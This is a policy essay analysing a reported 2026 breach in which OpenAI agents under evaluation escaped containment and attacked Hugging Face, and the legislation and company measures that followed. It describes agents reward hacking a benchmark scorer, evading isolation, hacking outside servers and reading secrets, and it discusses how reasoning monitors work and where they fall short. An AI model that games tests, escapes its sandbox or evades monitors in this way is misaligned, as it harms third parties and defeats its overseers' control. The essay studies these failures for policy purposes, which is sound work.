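No single crash could serve as the model for American car safety reform, because so many people died from so many causes. For decades reformers tried to prevent crashes through better roads and brakes, driver education and traffic law. By 1966 about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year, and Lupo describes how that toll helped change the approach. Reformers accepted that some crashes were unavoidable and pressed manufacturers to help people survive them, with seat belts and later airbags. A seat belt protects a passenger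 whether the driver was drunk, the road was icy or a tyre burst.

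## The Hugging Face breach of 2026 and the rules it prompted

In July 2026, AI models belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the models to attack it. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit weaknesses in software, and they got out of the test environment and attacked real computers.

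Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, two members of Congress introduced a bill to let the federal government order an AI system shut down, and they presented it as a response to the breach. Congress has not passed the bill and no later disaster has tested it, but its text fits even the breach badly.

### How a test became an attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant its agents, which are copies of a model that work through tasks autonomously, to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and began communicating through an improvised message board.

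METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, produced the main outside account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

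The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. Within four hours they had a general way to produce the hidden answers without solving the tasks, but some had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it. Others were looking for solutions, or for passwords and computing resources that the group could share.

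The worry about the scorer was mistaken, because OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found its answer. The attack therefore did not improve anyone's score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, adds that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had a very large allowance of computing effort and rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution.

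The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained access to the systems of a customer of Modal, a cloud company. By 19 July they had got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

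Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and admitted this the next day. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not released and did not plan to release. Investigators estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model for customers, accounted for roughly 5%.

### Too capable to hold, or badly held

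Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, sorted the first reactions into three groups in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), written on 29 July, a week after OpenAI's admission. Enthusiasts took the breach as proof of how good the models were. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "quite mind-blowing". People who fear that AI could destroy humanity drew the same conclusion about the models but were appalled, and the campaign group ControlAI renewed its call for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Many security specialists blamed OpenAI, which had admitted lowering the models' safeguards for the test. Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

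Klonick sides with the security specialists. She thinks OpenAI benefited from the idea that its models were too capable to contain, because apologizing on those terms also advertised the models as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. OpenAI (2026) announced at the top of its first disclosure that it and Hugging Face would "partner to address" the incident.

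Her main objection is that blaming a machine for being too powerful makes an off switch the obvious legal remedy. In her account, the problem was a company that disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and harmed a third party, with no outside oversight, no duty to disclose and no clear liability. She would require companies to report incidents, undergo independent audits of how they contain and test their models, meet security standards for internal testing and accept liability for harm to outsiders. She points out that people can support these rules without believing that models are about to go rogue.

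She also warns that path dependence would make a poor first choice hard to undo. Her example is the rule that filled websites with cookie notices, which survives although people know it achieves little. Replacing a rule like that takes more political agreement than starting from nothing, so Congress should diagnose the problem correctly before it picks a mechanism.

Her point about OpenAI's motives explains why one framing might spread, but it doesn't show whether the framing is true, since a company can profit from saying that its models are dangerous and also be right. Some people without that interest took a similar view. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major and perhaps final warning shot, meaning an event that makes worse future dangers vivid.

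### What the August reports changed

Klonick wrote four weeks before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, and much of what they found supports her. OpenAI had not applied the protections used on its public products to this test. It had systems that read models' written reasoning and flag bad behaviour, but did not run them on these evaluations. After the breach, its staff measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

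OpenAI's staff had also seen warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged the same kind of activity, and Axios reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff fixed the affected system and resumed testing, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, treats the report as evidence of large gaps in monitoring and governance.

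OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This claim calls for some caution because OpenAI improved the monitoring after the breach, using what it had learned from it. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the claim either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyze only the events of 7 to 13 July, and their agreement did not cover whether the safeguards worked.

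Other findings fit less well with Klonick's conclusion that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". OpenAI says it had tested its containment and that agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. On 8 July, staff rebuilt the affected system and revoked the agents' access, but agents were back on the internet the same day. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The three companies were probably careless to some degree, but models this capable are probably also hard to contain.

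The August reports also revealed a cause that had received little attention in July. During training, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts, and the training process had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. OpenAI thinks this may have strengthened the habit the model showed in the test. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report, OpenAI concluded that alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend) had failed as much as security had.

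So the best diagnosis is that both sides were partly right, and a rough sum shows how the two causes combine. Suppose the missing safeguards would have cut the number of agents joining the attack by a factor of 100:

- 700 ÷ 100 = 7 agents

This calculation is only illustrative, because OpenAI measured the drop in a separate evaluation and reported it as a reduction the safeguards can achieve. On these figures, the company's decision to run without the safeguards accounts for almost all of the attackers. But the remaining seven might have been enough to cause the breach, since a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face and hundreds were using it within hours. Seven weaker models would not have got in.

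Klonick's account of the cause was therefore incomplete, but her proposals hold up better. An auditor who finds that the monitors are switched off does more good if the model is dangerous, and a duty to report helps whether a company was careless or unlucky. Her proposals don't address how companies train models, which she could not have known to include.

### The case for a kill switch

Supporters of a kill switch point out that no American statute requires the developer of a powerful model to be able to turn it off. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, argues that AI is shifting from answering questions to taking actions, such as transferring money or running transport systems, and that government needs clear authority over a system that goes wrong. The other sponsor, Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants AI to keep advancing and describes human control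 as a matter of stewardship.

Campaign groups quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) give other reasons to support the bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network thinks companies that can stop their agents will be able to use them in riskier work, just as brakes allow cars to go fast. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praises the sponsors for acting before a crisis forces them to. The release also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Few people are likely to oppose an off switch for dangerous machines, so the figure is little help in judging this particular bill.

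The strongest argument for the bill is that the government already has a crude kill switch. In June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. Klonick treats this as a reason to doubt that a new power is necessary, and cites a legal scholar's complaint that the existing one has serious due-process problems. Supporters can answer that those problems are a reason to pass the bill, because a statute that says when officials may act, what they must report to Congress and how a company can appeal would be better than an export law stretched to do the same job.

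The case is weaker as a response to the events of July, because no published account describes OpenAI trying and failing to switch off a model. The company began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July, the day its monitoring flagged the intrusion into its own systems. It could have stopped them on 27 June, when the earlier alert came in, but staff judged that it did not need to.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

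The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website has seven subsections. In it, "the Secretary" means the secretary of homeland security.

| Subsection | What it would do | Bearing on the July breach |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Coverage | The Secretary updates each year which companies and systems the law covers. Purely non-commercial use is exempt. | The Secretary might be able to add unreleased models. |
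| (b) Shutdown capability | Companies must be able to stop a system, cut off its users and suspend risky accounts. They must report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. | OpenAI could already stop its tests. |
| (c) Emergency orders | After a covered incident, the Secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. The company must preserve the model and its records. | OpenAI was already stopping the tests when it traced the breach. |
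| (d) Enforcement | The Secretary may issue subpoenas and investigate. Fines reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order. | Officials could demand records, while METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's agreement. |
| (e) Minor violations | A trivial violation does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days. | None. |
| (f) Confidentiality | Freedom of information laws do not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit. | The public might have learned no more than OpenAI chose to publish. |
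| (g) Definitions | These settle which companies, systems and incidents the other subsections reach. | They probably exclude the breach. |

Parts of the bill are carefully drafted. The Secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before giving an order. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can then go to a federal appeals court. In writing the rules, the Secretary must consider graduated responses, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version, and the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. But Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power.

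Supporters describe the emergency power as broader than it is. Lieu's office says the government could act on a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under subsection (c) the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because some covered incidents can happen before anyone gets hurt, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down or hiding what it is doing from a monitor.

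The definitions matter most. A company is covered only if it passes three tests:

1. It operates an AI system whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million.
2. It makes that system available to third parties.
3. It earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year.

The research model behind most of the July attack fails the second and third tests, since OpenAI did not sell it or offer it to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol passes the second but could fail the third, because a model released in 2026 had no revenue in 2025. Read literally, the law would cover no model until the year after its release, by which time its maker might well have replaced it. A court might read "such technology" more loosely, to mean all of a company's AI systems together. Then OpenAI would be a covered company, though its unreleased model might still not be a covered system.

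The other obstacle is that a covered incident must, by definition, happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults.) Without those words, the breach would probably qualify on two grounds, because agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer and pursued a goal that nobody at OpenAI intended. The bill requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage for some kinds of incident, but not for these two.

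A lawyer could argue that the testing exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached Hugging Face, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and another company's servers are not a controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The Secretary could not settle the question by rule, because subsection (a) allows changes to the definitions of covered companies and systems but not to the definition of an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), published on 26 November, points to both gaps and lists as an open question whether the bill would cover an incident like Hugging Face's.

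Excluding testing makes sense because developers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose to learn about it, and they would do so less if every alarming result counted as an incident that could bring a federal order. The exclusion is wrong only because it has no limit. Congress could exempt whatever stays inside the test environment and count anything that reaches an outsider's computers. It would also need to drop the requirement that a system be on sale.

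The exclusion matters most in the reporting rule, the part of the bill that could have helped in July. If the 15-day rule had covered unreleased models under test, and the team that saw agents on the internet in late May had recognised this as an incident, OpenAI's report would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the team did not recognise it in May. If the 15 days had instead run from the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

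The mismatch arose because the bill's drafters could not have had the breach in mind. The text is stamped 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Lieu's office nevertheless wrote on 23 July that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the breach, along with any future case in which a *deployed* model goes rogue. Like the screening of checked bags after 9/11, the bill was proposed before the disaster that opened a policy window for it.

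In the breach, an unreleased model attacked outsiders during an unmonitored test, and staff who could have stopped it saw no need to. Most people who heard of the breach, however, heard that a rogue AI had escaped and that nobody could control it, and the bill suits that story well. A reform can fit the story of an event and still miss the facts, especially when the story is vivid, because people are then less likely to check it.

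### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act came out on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act and would do more about a repeat of the July breach, because it covers development and internal use as well as products. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues. Like Lieu's bill, it owes little to the breach. The Obernolte office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) traces it to a framework that Obernolte published in draft in June.

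The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not the model is on sale. Larger companies have more duties, and the top tier, which almost certainly includes OpenAI, is for those with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years.

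Large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks that covers decisions to use a model internally as well as decisions to release it. An independent auditor would check each year that the company was following the plan, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. Companies in the top tier would also need a licensed outside verifier with access to their records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). These duties address the lack of outside oversight in July, when nobody outside OpenAI was in a position to ask why the monitors were off.

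Developers would also have to report "loss of control" of a model to a new official in the Commerce Department. The bill excludes cases where a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. It has no similar exclusion for loss of control, so a court would probably conclude that Congress meant to include loss of control during tests. But the bill's definitions do not cover "loss of control", and a company could argue that it never lost control of agents it was able to switch off.

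The emergency power is wider than Lieu's in that the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use before any incident. It is narrower in that the secretary would first have to find in writing that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has suggested that the July breach did harm on that scale, though the bill lists a cyberattack without human oversight as one route to catastrophe. Orders would expire after 45 or 90 days, and the government would have to justify them at a hearing. The bill also makes this the only way a federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. Congress could not easily pass both bills as they stand, since Lieu's gives an overlapping power to a different department.

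The billion-dollar threshold also affects the audits. Because the plan deals with catastrophic risk, a company might treat the containment of an ordinary test as outside the plan, as OpenAI apparently did in practice when it left its monitors off. The bill does require a plan for responding to incidents and for preventing outsiders or insiders from copying a model. Trahan's summary lists penalties, which federal and state attorneys general would enforce, but no compensation for a company in Hugging Face's position. Of Klonick's four proposed remedies, the bill includes the incident reports, part of the audits and perhaps some security standards, but nothing on liability.

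Her warning about choices that are hard to undo applies to this bill too. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for the most advanced models, and it targets laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If Congress draws the categories badly, no state could demonstrate better ones. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June, 203 state legislators signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws in the draft that became the bill. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws where they protect people more than the federal law does.

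### Promises by the companies

The White House accord of September 2026 is the only government response so far that has taken effect. President Donald Trump signed it with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and the chief executives of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Its main measures are safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act's audits, these address the fact that the company in the breach was the only judge of its own precautions. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that skipped the audit would break no law, and Trump has described the aim as "self-policing".

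OpenAI's own measures fit the breach most closely, unsurprisingly, since the people who wrote them had just spent a month investigating it. The company paused one kind of training on models it intended to release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It has also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet.

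One change reverses the default behind the decision of 27 June, when the activity continued unless someone decided to stop it. When the monitors raise a severe alert, the staff on call are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reform is easy to adopt and applies whatever the model is doing, but it depends on the monitors raising an alert.

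The monitors are a narrower reform. OpenAI tuned them to the behaviour it had found in the July records, and they read what a model writes while it reasons. They would be less effective against a model whose written reasoning did not reveal its plans. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing."

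OpenAI recognised the danger of preparing only for the last event, writing that "future incidents may not resemble this one" and that it wanted general techniques. Its changes to training come closest to this goal. It now rewards models for recognising an impossible task and stopping, and it trains them to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority over them. These changes would matter as much in a customer's office as in a test. But they are the hardest for outsiders to verify, and the company can drop them without asking anyone.

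Outside investigation is the other voluntary measure. The METR and Redwood investigators took no payment from OpenAI and read about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning. Greenblatt calls this an excellent precedent. However, they could not examine the message boards of May and June, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans for preventing a repeat. Official inquiries tend to cover only one event, and this study was narrower still, covering one week of the event.

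METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask, among other things, whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, with narrower findings released earlier to give the public the basic facts.

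### Where the reforms stood in December 2026

| Measure | Feature of the breach it answers | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Models acting against their developer's wishes | Unreleased models, and probably tests | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | An unreleased model in internal use, and no duty to report | The meaning of "loss of control"; compensation for victims | Introduced; Trahan's changes exist only in outline |
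| White House accord | A company judging its own safeguards | Enforcement | Signed in September; voluntary |
| OpenAI's measures | Missing monitors, dismissed alerts, training that rewarded cheating | Other developers; OpenAI's freedom to change its mind | Announced by 26 August; voluntary |
| Outside investigation | Reliance on OpenAI's own account | The safeguards, and events outside 7 to 13 July | Published in August; no law requires another |

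Existing law may also play a part. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. If a court held OpenAI responsible for the damage to Hugging Face, the ruling would partly supply the liability rule that neither bill contains.

The two House bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before the session ends in early January. Lieu told an interviewer on 9 November that his could pass before then, which seems optimistic for a bill still in committee in late November. In the Senate, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it or on two rival AI bills.

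Prospects improve somewhat in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers with margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Lieu will then be the fourth-ranking House Democrat. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which could fill the gaps in his first one. Trump remains hostile to anything that might slow the industry, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The delay at least gives the sponsors time to rewrite their definitions using the August reports.

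## How a first AI disaster could leave safeguards too narrow

No AI incident has yet killed large numbers of people. According to the law firm Baker Botts' client note *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents disclosed by leading developers caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 prompted bills in Congress, but it harmed computer systems, so it is a poor guide to how governments would react to a disaster with many victims.

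There is no such disaster to study, so predictions about what would follow one have to draw on older disasters and existing proposals. After older disasters, hurried legislators tended to pass measures that had already been drafted and to focus on whatever made the event vivid. The four disasters below are invented, and the reforms are guesses based on this evidence.

### Four possible first disasters

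If a small group used an AI model to help it make and release a virus that killed thousands of people, legislators would probably require developers to test models for dangerous biological knowledge and make them refuse certain requests, and require companies that sell custom DNA to check what customers are buying. These rules would bind a few AI developers and the suppliers of biological materials. They would do little against a gang that used AI to attack hospital computers, and nothing about an AI agent that exceeded its instructions or a public office that relied on a faulty program. They might not even stop a repeat of the attack if the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, because people can retrain such a model so that it no longer refuses.

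If a gang used a commercial AI model to shut down payment systems for a week, reformers would ask why the company had sold the gang access. They would probably demand identity checks for anyone who wants a model's full hacking ability, and would require banks and utilities to repair software flaws faster. The identity checks could also cover biology customers, if someone thought to include them. But they would not stop an AI agent that goes wrong during a developer's own internal work, because no customer is involved. Faster repairs would protect against more threats, because neither gangs nor agents can exploit a repaired flaw.

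**An AI agent acting outside its instructions.** The Option Space, a newsletter, describes a hypothetical rogue AI system that shuts down electrical grids in several countries for a week before anyone contains it. Legislators would probably respond with the kill switch bill, limits on what agents may do without human approval, and monitoring of agents' actions. These duties would fall on developers and perhaps on companies that run agents. They would do little to prevent either kind of deliberate attack. A model that helps a terrorist or a thief is usually doing what its user asked, so a monitor that looks for disobedience would not flag it.

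**A failure of AI in a public service.** This could happen without a powerful model or bad intentions. For example, an ambulance service's program for ranking emergency calls might rank one kind of heart attack too low for months before anyone noticed the extra deaths. The likely reforms are testing before purchase, human review of decisions and a right of appeal. They would cover public bodies and their suppliers, many of which are much smaller than the companies that train the largest models. They would not guard against the first two disasters, or against the third unless the agent worked for a public body.

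In all four cases, rules aimed at how the harm began would not prevent most of the other disasters. Measures that limit harm once it has begun are useful in more kinds of disaster. Spare hospital capacity, for example, helps after a virus, a blackout or a cyberattack. In its June framework for AI legislation, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) proposes government investment of this kind, including disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure. It warns that these take years to build and cannot be set up in a crisis. Legislators would find such investments harder to present as a response to the disaster, because the investments don't punish or restrain whoever caused it.

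### What the law counts as an AI catastrophe

Some of the narrowing has already happened, because laws that define an AI catastrophe determine which disasters they reach. The most influential definition is in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a single incident of a listed kind. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the kinds:

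- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model commits a crime or a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

The second item excludes a gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on a bank, however much money the gang steals. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it does not apply to an ordinary program that ranks ambulance calls.

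Legislators have already rewritten the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, the final version has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and a similar focus on catastrophic risk. It therefore has similar gaps. It differs most in requiring developers to report incidents faster, within 72 hours. The final text also omits the third-party audits that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

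The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Suppliers of systems in areas that the Act calls high-risk, which include emergency calls and public benefits, will have to report such incidents. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them too. But the Act mostly doesn't cover research and testing done before a system goes on the market.

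The fourth definition is in a draft federal bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in autumn 2026 and Politico published on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

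| Definition | Biological attack aided by AI | Cyberattack by people using AI | Agent outside its instructions | Failure in a public service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Inside, if a frontier model gave expert-level help | Probably outside, because people directed it | Inside, if the model evaded control | Outside |
| EU serious incident | Arguably inside | Arguably inside | Inside once the system is on the market | Inside, even for one death, if the system is high-risk |
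| Anthropic's draft | Inside, but a chemical attack is outside | Probably inside | Inside, if the model evaded its developer's controls | Outside |

The American entries also depend on the size of the harm. Suppose that a faulty program wrongly stops benefits for 200,000 people, who lose $3,000 each:

- 200,000 × $3,000 = $600 million

A failure with losses well below $1 billion would not count under the law, even if a frontier model caused it by evading control. Fifty deaths at fifty hospitals over a year might not count either, because the law's threshold applies to each incident separately.

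New York, the FRONTIER Act in the House and Anthropic's draft bill have all copied California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The drafters had sensible reasons to copy them, since companies prefer consistent rules and legislators prefer figures that have already been negotiated. But nobody derived the figures from a record of AI disasters. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls them a compromise between people who wanted lower thresholds and an industry that wanted higher ones. If California's definition is too narrow, the other three are too narrow as well.

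### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would examine each company and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

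Much of the criticism concerned how hard the power would be to use, even in a disaster that fits the definition. Zvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who objected that officials would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin thought the bill would protect the public less than existing law does. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, because it gives officials almost no power to write further rules and makes emergency shutdowns harder. He also gave the best argument for limiting officials' powers, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse broad ones.

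Bullock's point about rules is the most relevant to narrowness, because if officials cannot amend a definition, they have to go back to Congress after the first disaster that falls outside it. The June framework was broader. It proposed that an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and it named a fourth danger missing from the draft's causes, the automation of research that could speed up the other three. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, asked how anyone could watch the summer's events and still think the June proposals were enough.

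Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company had changed the draft after the summer's incidents. A court could halt a developer's internal use of a model, and developers would have to report any model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The court's power is broad, but the reporting rule matches the Hugging Face breach almost exactly, so a model that caused trouble without leaving its developer's own network would have to qualify in some other way. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the company would revise the draft.

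### Reasons to expect worse narrowing than before

Reforms after an AI disaster could fit the event even more narrowly than in the older cases, partly because AI changes faster than ships or influenza. Icebergs drifted towards the same shipping routes for decades after the Titanic sank, whereas Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a group of AI agents could take control of the whole internet within six to 12 months. His forecast may be wrong, but legislation is slow enough that a rule about last year's agents could be out of date before it takes effect. New York's law, whose first version dates from 2025, will only begin to apply in 2027.

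Thresholds in computing power lose their reach as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that a model able to help with a biological weapon takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today and that the requirement halves every year:

- after two years: 1 × 10²⁶, exactly California's threshold
- after three years: 5 × 10²⁵, outside California's law

Anthropic's framework sets its threshold at 10²⁵, which on the same assumption would last a little over five years. The company accepts that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense. Its framework also exempts any developer that neither earns more than $500 million a year from AI nor spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, whatever its model can do. This spares small companies the cost of compliance, but terrorists could also use a dangerous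 model made by a small developer.

After a first AI disaster, officials would also have only one event to learn from, as British planners did with SARS. Officials would probably use the AI disaster's death toll in their plans, whether or not it was typical.

A federal law that overrides state laws would remove one way of noticing gaps in the safeguards. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, fears that passing a weak bill would close the current policy window and hold off stronger rules later. Cimino says Anthropic wants any override to be narrow and will redraft that part of the bill to make clear that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

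### Reasons to expect less

Legislators wrote several of these rules before any disaster, so no single event shaped them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which are plans for finding and managing dangers. It cites laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. California's list of dangers already covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which makes it broader than a list a legislature would be likely to write in the month after a biological attack. The next reform would probably amend this list, which is easier than writing a new one.

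The states also regulate AI in many other ways. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national rulebook, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group cites the count as evidence of a costly patchwork. These laws may cover some failures that the laws on catastrophe do not, though a count of bills cannot show how many.

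Reporting rules are widening too. In Anthropic's June framework, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, has no such condition. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog analysis of the bill, three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm, but the government could still act only on very large dangers. An official could therefore learn of a dozen worrying events in public services or small companies and have no authority to do anything about them, but would still know about them when Congress next wrote a law.

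### The dispute over warning shots

People who fear advanced AI disagree about whether a smaller disaster would make governments act well. Those who think it would argue that AI catastrophe is too abstract for most politicians until something goes wrong. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had some of this effect without a disaster. The Option Space credits it with prompting amendments to the EU's AI Act and new government AI safety institutes, though the international summit that followed at Bletchley Park in Britain produced only non-binding declarations.

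The Option Space looked at older disasters and found that a warning shot was more likely to lead to an international agreement when a suitable institution already existed, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, political interests were aligned and solutions were available. The ozone layer is its clearest case. Scientists proposed in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying it, and for ten years the chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation. The discovery of a hole over Antarctica in 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then, a UN agency had set up the framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and come to support regulation.

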